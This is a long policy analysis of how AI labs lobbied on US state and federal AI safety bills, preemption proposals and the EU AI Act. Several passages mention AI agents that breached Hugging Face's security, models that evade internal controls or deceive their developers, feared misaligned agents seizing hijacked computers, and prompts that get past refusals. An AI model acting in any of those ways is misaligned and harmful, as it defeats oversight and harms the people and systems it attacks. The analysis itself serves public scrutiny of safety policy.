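OpenAI tended to resist bills while legislators could still change them and support them once they had passed. This looks bad, because a company that had merely accepted defeat would behave in much the same way. There are innocent explanations too. Bills change until the last moment, so a cautious company may wait for the final text. Lehane also acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills, and wrote that it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". AI did advance quickly in those months, and it would be more worrying if a company never changed its position in response.

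Still, OpenAI's position has changed. In August 2025 it proposed that a voluntary agreement with CAISI should satisfy state law. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked for mandatory federal rules. OpenAI also accepted independent audits, which SB 53 did not require. One of the four bills it endorsed that month, SB 813, would let California designate organizations qualified to assess AI risks. As Lehane describes it, the bill would help create a supply of evaluators but would not require labs to use them.

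The August request to California is the best evidence of a real change, because no legislature had forced OpenAI to make it. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls. In September Lehane added that companies should have to notify an organization promptly if their models broke through its security and gained access to protected systems or data.

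Those rules would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but they are fairly narrow. OpenAI described incidents where a model bypasses a third party's security and compromises its confidential information, so a model that deceived its own developers without attacking anyone else might go unreported. OpenAI made the request a month after an embarrassing breach, when asking for tougher rules was also a good way to limit the damage to its reputation. But companies in that position often say nothing, or argue that the existing law is enough.

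OpenAI's change in position seems real but late. The minimum it accepts has risen from voluntary agreements to published frameworks and then to annual audits, and it still resists the next step. If OpenAI endorses the Massachusetts evaluations only after both chambers have passed them, that would fit the earlier pattern. Support while the committee is still negotiating would be much stronger evidence that its views have changed.

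### How much a lab gives up by supporting these laws

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is, by itself, weak evidence of what the company would do if keeping a safety promise meant giving up a lot. If the bill mostly requires what the labs already do, Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. It already had a safety framework, the reporting deadline was the one it had requested, and the fines were small. Any lab in that position could have endorsed the bill for the good publicity, including one that meant to cut corners on safety later.

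A more suspicious version is that companies support regulation to hurt competitors. When Amodei argued in June 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, Reason wrote that "skepticism is warranted whenever the head of an incumbent firm calls for more regulation". The skepticism is healthy, but these laws exempt most small rivals. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its large competitors if its safety documentation were better than theirs and a law made all of it public.

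Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is harder to explain this way. The shield would have protected Anthropic too, and a company that builds models it considers dangerous has an obvious interest in such protection. How much Anthropic gave up by opposing the bill depends on how likely the bill was to pass, and it gave up nothing if the bill was going to fail anyway.

The Massachusetts evaluations would burden a lab more than SB 53. They would recur every four months, which makes them an installment cost in Quek's terms, and outsiders would publish conclusions that the lab couldn't edit. With a stock market listing ahead, Anthropic had a lot to lose from a damning public finding about one of its models. A lab that expected to fail such evaluations would be unwise to ask for them. Anthropic may expect to do better than OpenAI and Google, in which case the publicity would help it. Even then, its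 confidence would be some evidence about its models, since it knows more about them than anyone else does.

The fact that SB 53 was easy to support also counts against the companies that didn't support it. If the law required so little, OpenAI could have endorsed it in August 2025 instead of seeking a way around it, and Google could have told TechNet's critics that it disagreed with its own association. The burden of complying with such a light law can't explain much of their reluctance. A general dislike of state regulation explains more of it, and the labs that opposed the Massachusetts evaluations have said as much.

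Neither the enacted state laws nor the bill the Massachusetts Senate passed gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic has therefore supported increasingly strong measures to inform the public that leave the lab to decide whether to proceed. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a court order before any harm had occurred, and Anthropic listed that power among its concerns.

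## Campaigns for federal preemption of state AI laws

OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts evaluations mainly because a state would require them. Since March 2025, OpenAI and other companies have asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, which would remove such requirements. How much this request reveals about a company depends on what it wants to replace the state laws with.

### How preemption works

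Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, even where a company could obey both state and federal rules. Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can displace a state law, so a president can't do it alone.

A few words in a federal law decide how much state law it displaces. Bullock (2026) compares some common formulas in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). A clause covering state laws "relating to" AI would displace any state law with a connection to AI. The federal anti-spam law displaces only state laws that expressly regulate its subject. Courts often look at a state law's effect as well as its wording. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because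 the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which states had no power to regulate.

If Congress preempts state AI laws without replacing them, the result is deregulation. If it adopts a weak standard, labs follow one set of rules instead of several and give up little freedom. A strong standard could protect the public better than the state laws did, because federal agencies have far more money and expertise than any state. But it would become less adequate as models improve, and if it is also a ceiling, states can't set stricter rules until Congress acts again.

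In the table, a standard is strong if outsiders judge the lab's safety work against more than the lab's own rules and an authority can act on what they find.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal replacement | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None | Nothing |
| Defense bill attempt, November 2025 | Enforcement of state AI laws | No agreed safety standard | Nothing |
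| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but it threatened lawsuits and lost funding | None | Nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and any that impose "undue burdens" | A minimally burdensome standard | Weak |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Fairly strong, with gaps in enforcement |
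| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | Similar duties, federal minimum standards, emergency orders | Strong |

### The ten-year moratorium

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. On 13 March, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws on frontier models. It counted 781 state AI bills and argued that burdensome state laws would help China. Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, under a national framework focused on security. Anthropic, which had replied a week before OpenAI, asked for government testing of models, stronger export controls and better security at labs, but did not ask for preemption.

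OpenAI's request belongs near the bottom of the scale because it would have replaced binding state laws with voluntary cooperation. Google at least wanted a national framework, but it did not make preemption conditional on any particular duty for developers.

Altman made a similar case to senators in May, at the hearing where he called pre-release vetting "disastrous". He said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules and asked for one light-touch federal framework. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also testified, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

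On 22 May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would broadly have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use. Bullock writes that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

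In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the moratorium the same month, so people inside at least one of these companies disagreed about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in his own name because he thought a ten-year ban was far too blunt. He was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state laws if Congress passed one.

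Senators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but the compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition, because some senators who had worked for a moratorium voted to remove it after the compromise failed. The vote mattered to states that were writing their own AI rules. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, and the Carnegie Endowment reported that in July Wiener proposed the stronger transparency rules that became part of SB 53. California could have passed SB 53 under the moratorium but not enforced it.

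Lobbying for the moratorium reflects worse on a company than opposing SB 1047 did. A company that disliked SB 1047 could have preferred a better law, whereas the moratorium would have blocked good and bad state laws alike without supplying a federal one. Most state AI bills concern matters such as hiring, chatbots and fake images, so a company may innocently have wanted relief from those and given little thought to catastrophes. It may also have expected Congress to write safety rules later. But a company in that position could have asked senators to exempt laws on catastrophic risk. The evidence is less direct for Google, Meta and Microsoft than for OpenAI, because it comes from press reports about lobbyists, while OpenAI published its request.

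### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

By 19 November 2025, Republican leaders were trying again to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They were circulating language that they wanted to attach to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump had called for a single federal standard, but there was no agreed text for one that dealt with frontier safety.

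The attempt failed within weeks. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans had sought compromises that would let states protect children and prevent fraud. Those compromises would not have helped laws like New York's RAISE Act, which Trump continued to oppose. A super PAC that favored preemption was already preparing to spend millions against the act's sponsor, though its campaign doesn't show what any particular lab asked for.

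On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and it threatened some states' broadband funding. It imposed no safety duties on developers to replace the state laws. California stood to be affected most, having enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

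The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since that order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Its claim about the president is well supported, but whether an agency can cancel these laws depends on the powers Congress has given it. Still, the threat of lawsuits and lost money can discourage a state from passing a law even if the state would win in court.

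According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and adopt a minimally burdensome national standard. Under this framework, states could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers, decide where data centers may be built, and set rules for their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House considered "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

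SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate how developers test and secure their models, and none of those exceptions clearly covers either law. The framework would therefore have preempted the laws on catastrophic risk but left many laws on everyday harms in place.

The administration had wanted almost no rules for AI, but its attitude changed after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock describes officials moving from dismissing such risks to discussing mandatory licensing within a few months. On 12 June, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the public by barring foreign nationals from the model under export control laws, which Congress had written for other purposes.

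### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft in the first week of June, joined by two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and, according to Bullock, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan had favored stronger oversight of AI. In their bargain, he got a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, and she got federal safety duties for the labs.

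The draft's duties went further than any state's in several respects. Licensed auditors would assess whether a lab's precautions were adequate, which the Illinois audits mostly do not. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a lab would have to report certain critical safety incidents even if nobody had been harmed. That would have narrowed the gap in SB 53 that the attack on Hugging Face later exposed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that the draft also offered CAISI, the federal AI testing center, $100 million a year for three years.

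Bullock thinks the most valuable part of the draft was rulemaking, the power of a federal agency to fill in a law's details and update them. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California can't do that under SB 53, and Bullock cites xAI, which complies by publishing a bare and general document. In Illinois, labs choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock argues that a federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of lax ones.

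The draft still left the most important decision, whether to release a model, with the lab. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* called the proposal "arguably stronger than the current state frameworks" but noted that no federal agency could veto a release. Bullock added that a lab might not have to act on an auditor's recommendations. The draft protected whistleblowers who reported violations of federal law but not those who reported serious but legal dangers. Trahan's office signaled it might fix both problems.

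The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how many state laws the draft would displace. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new standard. The document also listed a California law that makes developers summarize their training data. Bullock expects courts to read the clause more broadly, because the draft's definition of "development" covered work from setting training objectives to deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. He thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have displaced state rules on chatbots used by children.

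Bullock worried more about the laws that states had yet to write. California, New York and Illinois had passed early laws that their supporters expected to build on, and a three-year freeze would have blocked stronger ones from 2027 through 2029, when models will probably be much more dangerous. He concluded that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI anyone had proposed, but that its preemption meant it would do more harm than good as written. He would gladly have accepted a narrower trade, in which a federal law on audits, transparency and incident reports replaced only state laws on those subjects.

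His conclusion depends on a guess that states will keep passing AI safety laws much more easily than Congress, as they have so far. If they do, giving up three years of state laws for a fixed federal standard looks like a bad trade. Someone who expects Congress to keep strengthening its own law could reasonably disagree. The three-year limit makes the draft less risky, but CAISI's powers would also have expired after three years, leaving Congress to negotiate the whole bargain again.

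Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. The ceiling comparison fairly describes the draft's effect on future laws. In Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the public would get "nothing in return", which is hard to reconcile with the mandatory audits by licensed outsiders. Gizmodo also cited a poll in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk". Few people would say yes to weakening such laws, so the result is little evidence of what voters think of trading them for federal ones.

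### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, which dropped the earlier draft's sections on education and the workforce and covered only frontier AI. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

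A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The spending test covers well-funded companies that SB 53's revenue test can miss because they have little to sell yet. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI. It must also have a licensed verifier assess whether its precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks.

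A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage. The Under Secretary would also license the verifiers, and would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the lab had failed to fix it. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict with the labs that pay them. But the act protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless verifier could lose its license but would be unlikely to owe damages.

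The biggest addition is a federal power to stop a model. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The lab normally gets a warning first and a chance to fix the problem, but not if the danger is too urgent.
2. The lab can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order.
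3. The Secretary can then issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it after making a new finding.
4. The lab can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully break one could go to prison for up to ten years. Because the power covers internal use, it would apply to the unreleased models that worry employees at OpenAI and Anthropic.

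The labs would also gain something from this. The act makes these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab would get written reasons and a hearing, which Anthropic had no statutory right to when it lost Fable. But one political appointee, the Secretary of Commerce, would make the decision. Bullock noted that the secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

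The act would preempt state laws on three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reports. States could keep laws that don't target AI developers and laws that protect children from AI, and they could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. A state law that made labs pay for the harm they caused would also seem to survive, because liability is not one of the three subjects. This is close to the narrow trade that Bullock wanted, and his verdict on the June draft doesn't automatically apply to the new bill. The evaluations proposed in Massachusetts, however, clearly fall under outside audits and evaluations.

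Some problems remain in the version introduced in July:

- The preemption section has no end date, unlike the three-year limit in the draft.
- It forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". If that covers existing laws, California would lose SB 53 as soon as the act passed, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would start a year later.
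- It applies to anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only above the computing threshold. No state could require risk disclosures from the maker of a small, specialized biology model, the kind of model Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047, and the federal law wouldn't require them either.
- The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but can't lower it, which will matter if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

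Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the act better than the draft but objected to its preemption of state AI laws and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Leaving out such a channel is odd in a law that depends so heavily on what labs disclose, and it should be easy to fix.

### What the labs asked for in 2026

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week as the Great American AI Act draft. The blueprint combined "reverse federalism" and mandatory CAISI testing with preemption of state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". It also ruled out blanket protection from liability, two months after OpenAI backed a broad liability shield in Illinois. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, an outside commentary, thezvi described the proposal as accepting federal duties in exchange for preemption, and thought this could be a good trade if the details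 were right.

This was a much better offer than OpenAI's in March 2025, when it had proposed only voluntary cooperation in exchange for the same relief. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line reading of the blueprint, Khan (2026) found that Congress can displace state laws in a day, but reliable tests for loss of control, a working market of auditors and enough staff at CAISI would take years. If Congress acted on preemption first, working state laws would disappear before the federal system could replace them. OpenAI could meet this concern by asking that preemption wait until the federal system is running.

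Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. It asked Congress not to block state laws unless it replaced them with a rigorous federal law. It also proposed testing modeled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic now wanted more in exchange for preemption than it had the previous summer, when Amodei would have accepted a transparency standard. By December 2026 he was arguing that federal rules should be a minimum that states could exceed, although a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October would have overridden some state laws.

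Google, Meta and Microsoft have spoken on federal preemption mostly through industry groups. They helped found one of these, AI Progress, along with Amazon and OpenAI. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, AI Progress praised a congressional task force's report whose many recommendations included studying preemption.

TechNet, which represents Google among others, said the June draft should advance a conversation about national rules while "avoiding a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". When the FRONTIER Act appeared, TechNet said America needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, supported the June draft in general but wanted changes to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime". The auditing rules were among the draft's strongest replacements for the state laws, so weakening them would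 keep the preemption but leave weaker federal rules in place of those laws. Google and Meta may not share NetChoice's position.

### The case for one national law

The argument against a "patchwork" of state laws combines several claims, and some are better than others.

One argument for preemption is that a lab sells the same model in every state, so it could face several audits a year under different standards and have to send confidential documents to many offices, any of which might leak them. As Lehane argued, that would take resources away from safety work. One demanding state can also set policy for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there.

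State laws on catastrophic risk do not yet form much of a patchwork. The California, New York and Illinois laws are close copies of one another. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a lab can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest deadline in each case. OpenAI's count of 781 bills included AI bills of every kind, and most state bills never become law. The Massachusetts evaluations would add a real cost because they are demanding, not because they contradict another state's rules, so a federal law requiring the same evaluations would cost a lab about as much.

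The second claim is that the risk itself is national. Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". They are clearly right, and Bullock's version of the argument is more practical. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, only the federal government will have the expertise and legal authority to deal with it. Regulators take years to learn their job, so Congress should start building that capacity now.

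This is a strong argument for a federal law. But Congress could build up CAISI and require audits while letting states do more, much as it sets a minimum wage that states may exceed. To justify blocking stricter state rules, the labs need to show that those rules would do harm. Their best arguments are probably the risk of leaks and the shortage of qualified evaluators.

The third claim is that state laws help China. If safety duties slow American labs enough to matter, federal duties will slow them too, so the argument supports light rules more than uniform ones. It is stronger against contradictory rules, which burden labs without adding safety, but the frontier laws contain few of these. The argument has also been harder for labs to make since the autumn of 2026, when several of their leaders said the industry should slow down.

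Perhaps the best reason to accept preemption is that many Republicans want it, and a safety law needs votes from both parties. In the announcement published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act as an imperfect bill that could "actually pass this Congress". On this view, safety advocates should concede preemption in exchange for a strong federal law, but not for a weak one. Companies that asked for preemption in exchange for nothing were asking Congress to give away its main bargaining chip.

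### Which labs backed a binding federal standard

A lab that sincerely prefers national rules should support a serious federal bill, but there were few chances to do so before June 2026. Bullock describes most earlier federal AI bills as inoffensive and names only a couple of exceptions. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have made federal testing compulsory for the most advanced models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, so a company that wanted binding federal rules could have pointed to it when Republicans pursued preemption that November.

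Obernolte and Trahan created the next opportunity. By mid-July, OpenAI had written in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that it was "encouraged" that leaders in both chambers were "investing serious effort" in proposals, and that it had had constructive conversations with many of those leaders. OpenAI praised the effort but did not commit to a particular bill. The sponsors announced the FRONTIER Act about a week later, in a statement that quotes six members of Congress but no companies.

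OpenAI has some excuse for not endorsing the FRONTIER Act, since the text was new and a company may want changes before it endorses anything. OpenAI had also published its own detailed proposal, with mandatory testing and audits, which went further than the statements from the trade groups of Google, Meta and Microsoft. But the act includes a power to stop a model against the developer's wishes, which OpenAI's proposal left out. If OpenAI endorsed the act with that power intact, it would be stronger evidence of commitment than its support for the state laws, because none of those could take the final decision away from the company.

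Anthropic has gone further on paper, since it asked for the government to have the power to block releases before that power was in the FRONTIER Act. In 2024, it disliked a similar power in SB 1047. It may trust federal experts more than a state's lawyers, or it may have become more worried about its models. The government's withdrawal of Fable also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to want clear rules, but this can't explain the change because it happened two days after the framework came out.

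The evidence against the labs is strongest for 2025, when OpenAI sought preemption in return for voluntary cooperation, and lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pushed for a moratorium on state laws without any federal rules. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both attached real duties to preemption, but by then several states had passed laws and the administration had begun to restrict models on its own. These changes made a federal law more attractive to any lab, whether or not it was trustworthy.

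### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a preemption law. Dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month, the legislative tracker LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, but not yet the full text, Targeted News Service reported.

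The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, that the patchwork of state laws will probably survive the election, and that a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. With Democrats controlling Congress and Trump able to veto its bills, preemption with nothing in return is unlikely for the next two years, and companies that want relief from state laws will probably have to accept federal duties to get it.

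## Private drafts and leaked lobbying documents

Companies write public letters knowing that journalists, employees and customers will read them. They also send position papers, amendments and sometimes whole draft bills to the officials working on a law, and usually nobody else sees these.

A company earns no public goodwill from a request the public can't see, so it has less reason to ask for something merely because it sounds responsible. Legal drafting also forces a company to make choices it could leave open in an essay. A bill that lets the government block a dangerous model has to specify which official decides, how quickly that official can act, and who has to prove what.

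Even in private lobbying documents, a company is trying to persuade someone. It may ask for less than it wants because it thinks nothing stronger can pass, or for more than it expects to get, to leave room for concessions. A single draft rarely shows which, or who approved it. The public sees very few of these documents. The US freedom-of-information law doesn't cover Congress, so a draft sent there usually becomes public only if somebody leaks it. A lab whose drafts have never leaked may therefore look more consistent than it is, and it deserves no credit merely because OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents became public and its own did not.

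### OpenAI's papers to the European Union

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME in June 2023, traces OpenAI's contacts with officials working on the EU's AI Act. It uses documents from freedom-of-information requests to the European Commission. Drafts of the act imposed strict duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI mainly asked that its general-purpose models, such as GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, not count as high-risk.

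Three OpenAI employees raised the issue with Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. A Commission source told TIME that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper that was more specific. It asked them to:

- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work, and rely on labeling instead
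- let developers update their systems for safety reasons without first going through a potentially long official assessment
- exempt some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check

OpenAI got much of this in the version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. Parliament left out the amendment, along with earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It gave providers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and measures against illegal content. It also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so the papers don't show how much of this was due to OpenAI. Parliament's version still had to go through another round of negotiations before becoming law.

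By then Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global AI regulation, and a month earlier he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He had also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU AI Act, but later said the company had no plans to leave.

The contrast between OpenAI's private and public positions is weaker than it first appears. The white paper came eight months before Altman's testimony and concerned models far less capable than the ones he wanted the government to license. OpenAI could consistently believe that GPT-3 needed no special treatment and that a much stronger successor would need it. The disputed parts of the act also dealt with matters like hiring and exams, so OpenAI's lobbying on them is little evidence of how it would handle a model that could kill people. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers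 had asked for its views and that the act had since changed substantially.

The white paper's reasoning is more troubling than its requests, because OpenAI appeared to suggest that its own measures against misuse should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. It described these measures at length and called its approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarized the message as "trust us to self-regulate" and complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety work but objected when anyone proposed making that work the legal minimum. Three years later OpenAI made a similar request in California, asking the state to treat a voluntary agreement with a federal agency as compliance with state rules.

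At a meeting on 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. It told them that instructions could make the model refuse to explain, for example, how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that researchers had shown how to get past those refusals with the right prompts. A company's demonstration of its own safeguards is therefore a poor substitute for a test by someone trying to break them.

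### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had written and had been showing to congressional offices. The draft attracted much attention partly because Anthropic has long argued that leading the AI race gives it a voice in Washington, which it can use to press for adequate safety rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which had been before Congress since July.

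Both bills would have outsiders assess the labs' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act requires federally licensed verifiers for the largest developers, while Anthropic's draft had no licenses or standards for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. According to Stanciuc, labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

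Hashim quotes LawAI's Charlie Bullock predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The rule on payment wouldn't have prevented this, because a lab that disliked a strict evaluator could have hired a more lenient one the next year. Evaluators would have had to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but that duty would have helped only if they looked hard enough to find the risk.

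The draft allowed the government to block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc, citing Politico, adds that the danger had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The numbers match those in California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a company must assess and disclose. A threshold at least that high is reasonable for government action to stop a product.

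The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had hurt nobody and done minimal damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A court might well decide that a danger 6 to 12 months away isn't imminent. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same limitation, so neither bill gives the government a good way to act on a warning like Amodei's.

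The bills differ most in how the government would stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce halt a model first and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so a judge with no technical training would give the government's experts no more weight than the lab's.

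The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noticed that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since preventing it would be the purpose of the case. But only the developer's lawyers could cite a sentence in the statute telling the court to consider the harm they were arguing about.

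According to Hashim, the draft also gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for model safety. Without the rulemaking power in the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027, and a company that considers this possible has little reason to think rules written in 2026 will stay adequate. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

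### What the draft would have done to state laws

The draft mostly followed the FRONTIER Act on preemption. It would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights.

The draft went further than the FRONTIER Act by also aiming to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Because the federal route was so slow, Calvin concluded that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order against a frontier model, even though the bill was meant to give the government a new power to stop dangerous models.

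The preemption clause also conflicted with Anthropic's support for the independent evaluations proposed in Massachusetts. A federal law that displaced state rules on outside evaluation would have eliminated those evaluations, and Anthropic's draft called for self-certified evaluators instead.

Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act. It had good provisions on company security, and it addressed models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a version written before the attack on Hugging Face made escaped models a prominent worry. Congress could add these provisions to the Act without adopting the rest of Anthropic's draft.

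Apart from the clause on suspending models, the draft's preemption was also close to the narrow trade Bullock had said in July he would accept. But the draft left out rulemaking, the part of the federal proposal he valued most.

### Anthropic's defense

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced much of his statement, with rebuttals, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had been promoting the ideas in its June framework for months, and that policymakers wanted to see them as a bill. He said his team had shared the draft with a few offices, and that it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, were too new to put into legal language.

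Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He wrote that any override of state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the draft favored the states wherever it was ambiguous. The draft also left whistleblower laws and state liability law alone. But he called the wording "not precise enough" and promised a revision that would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere.

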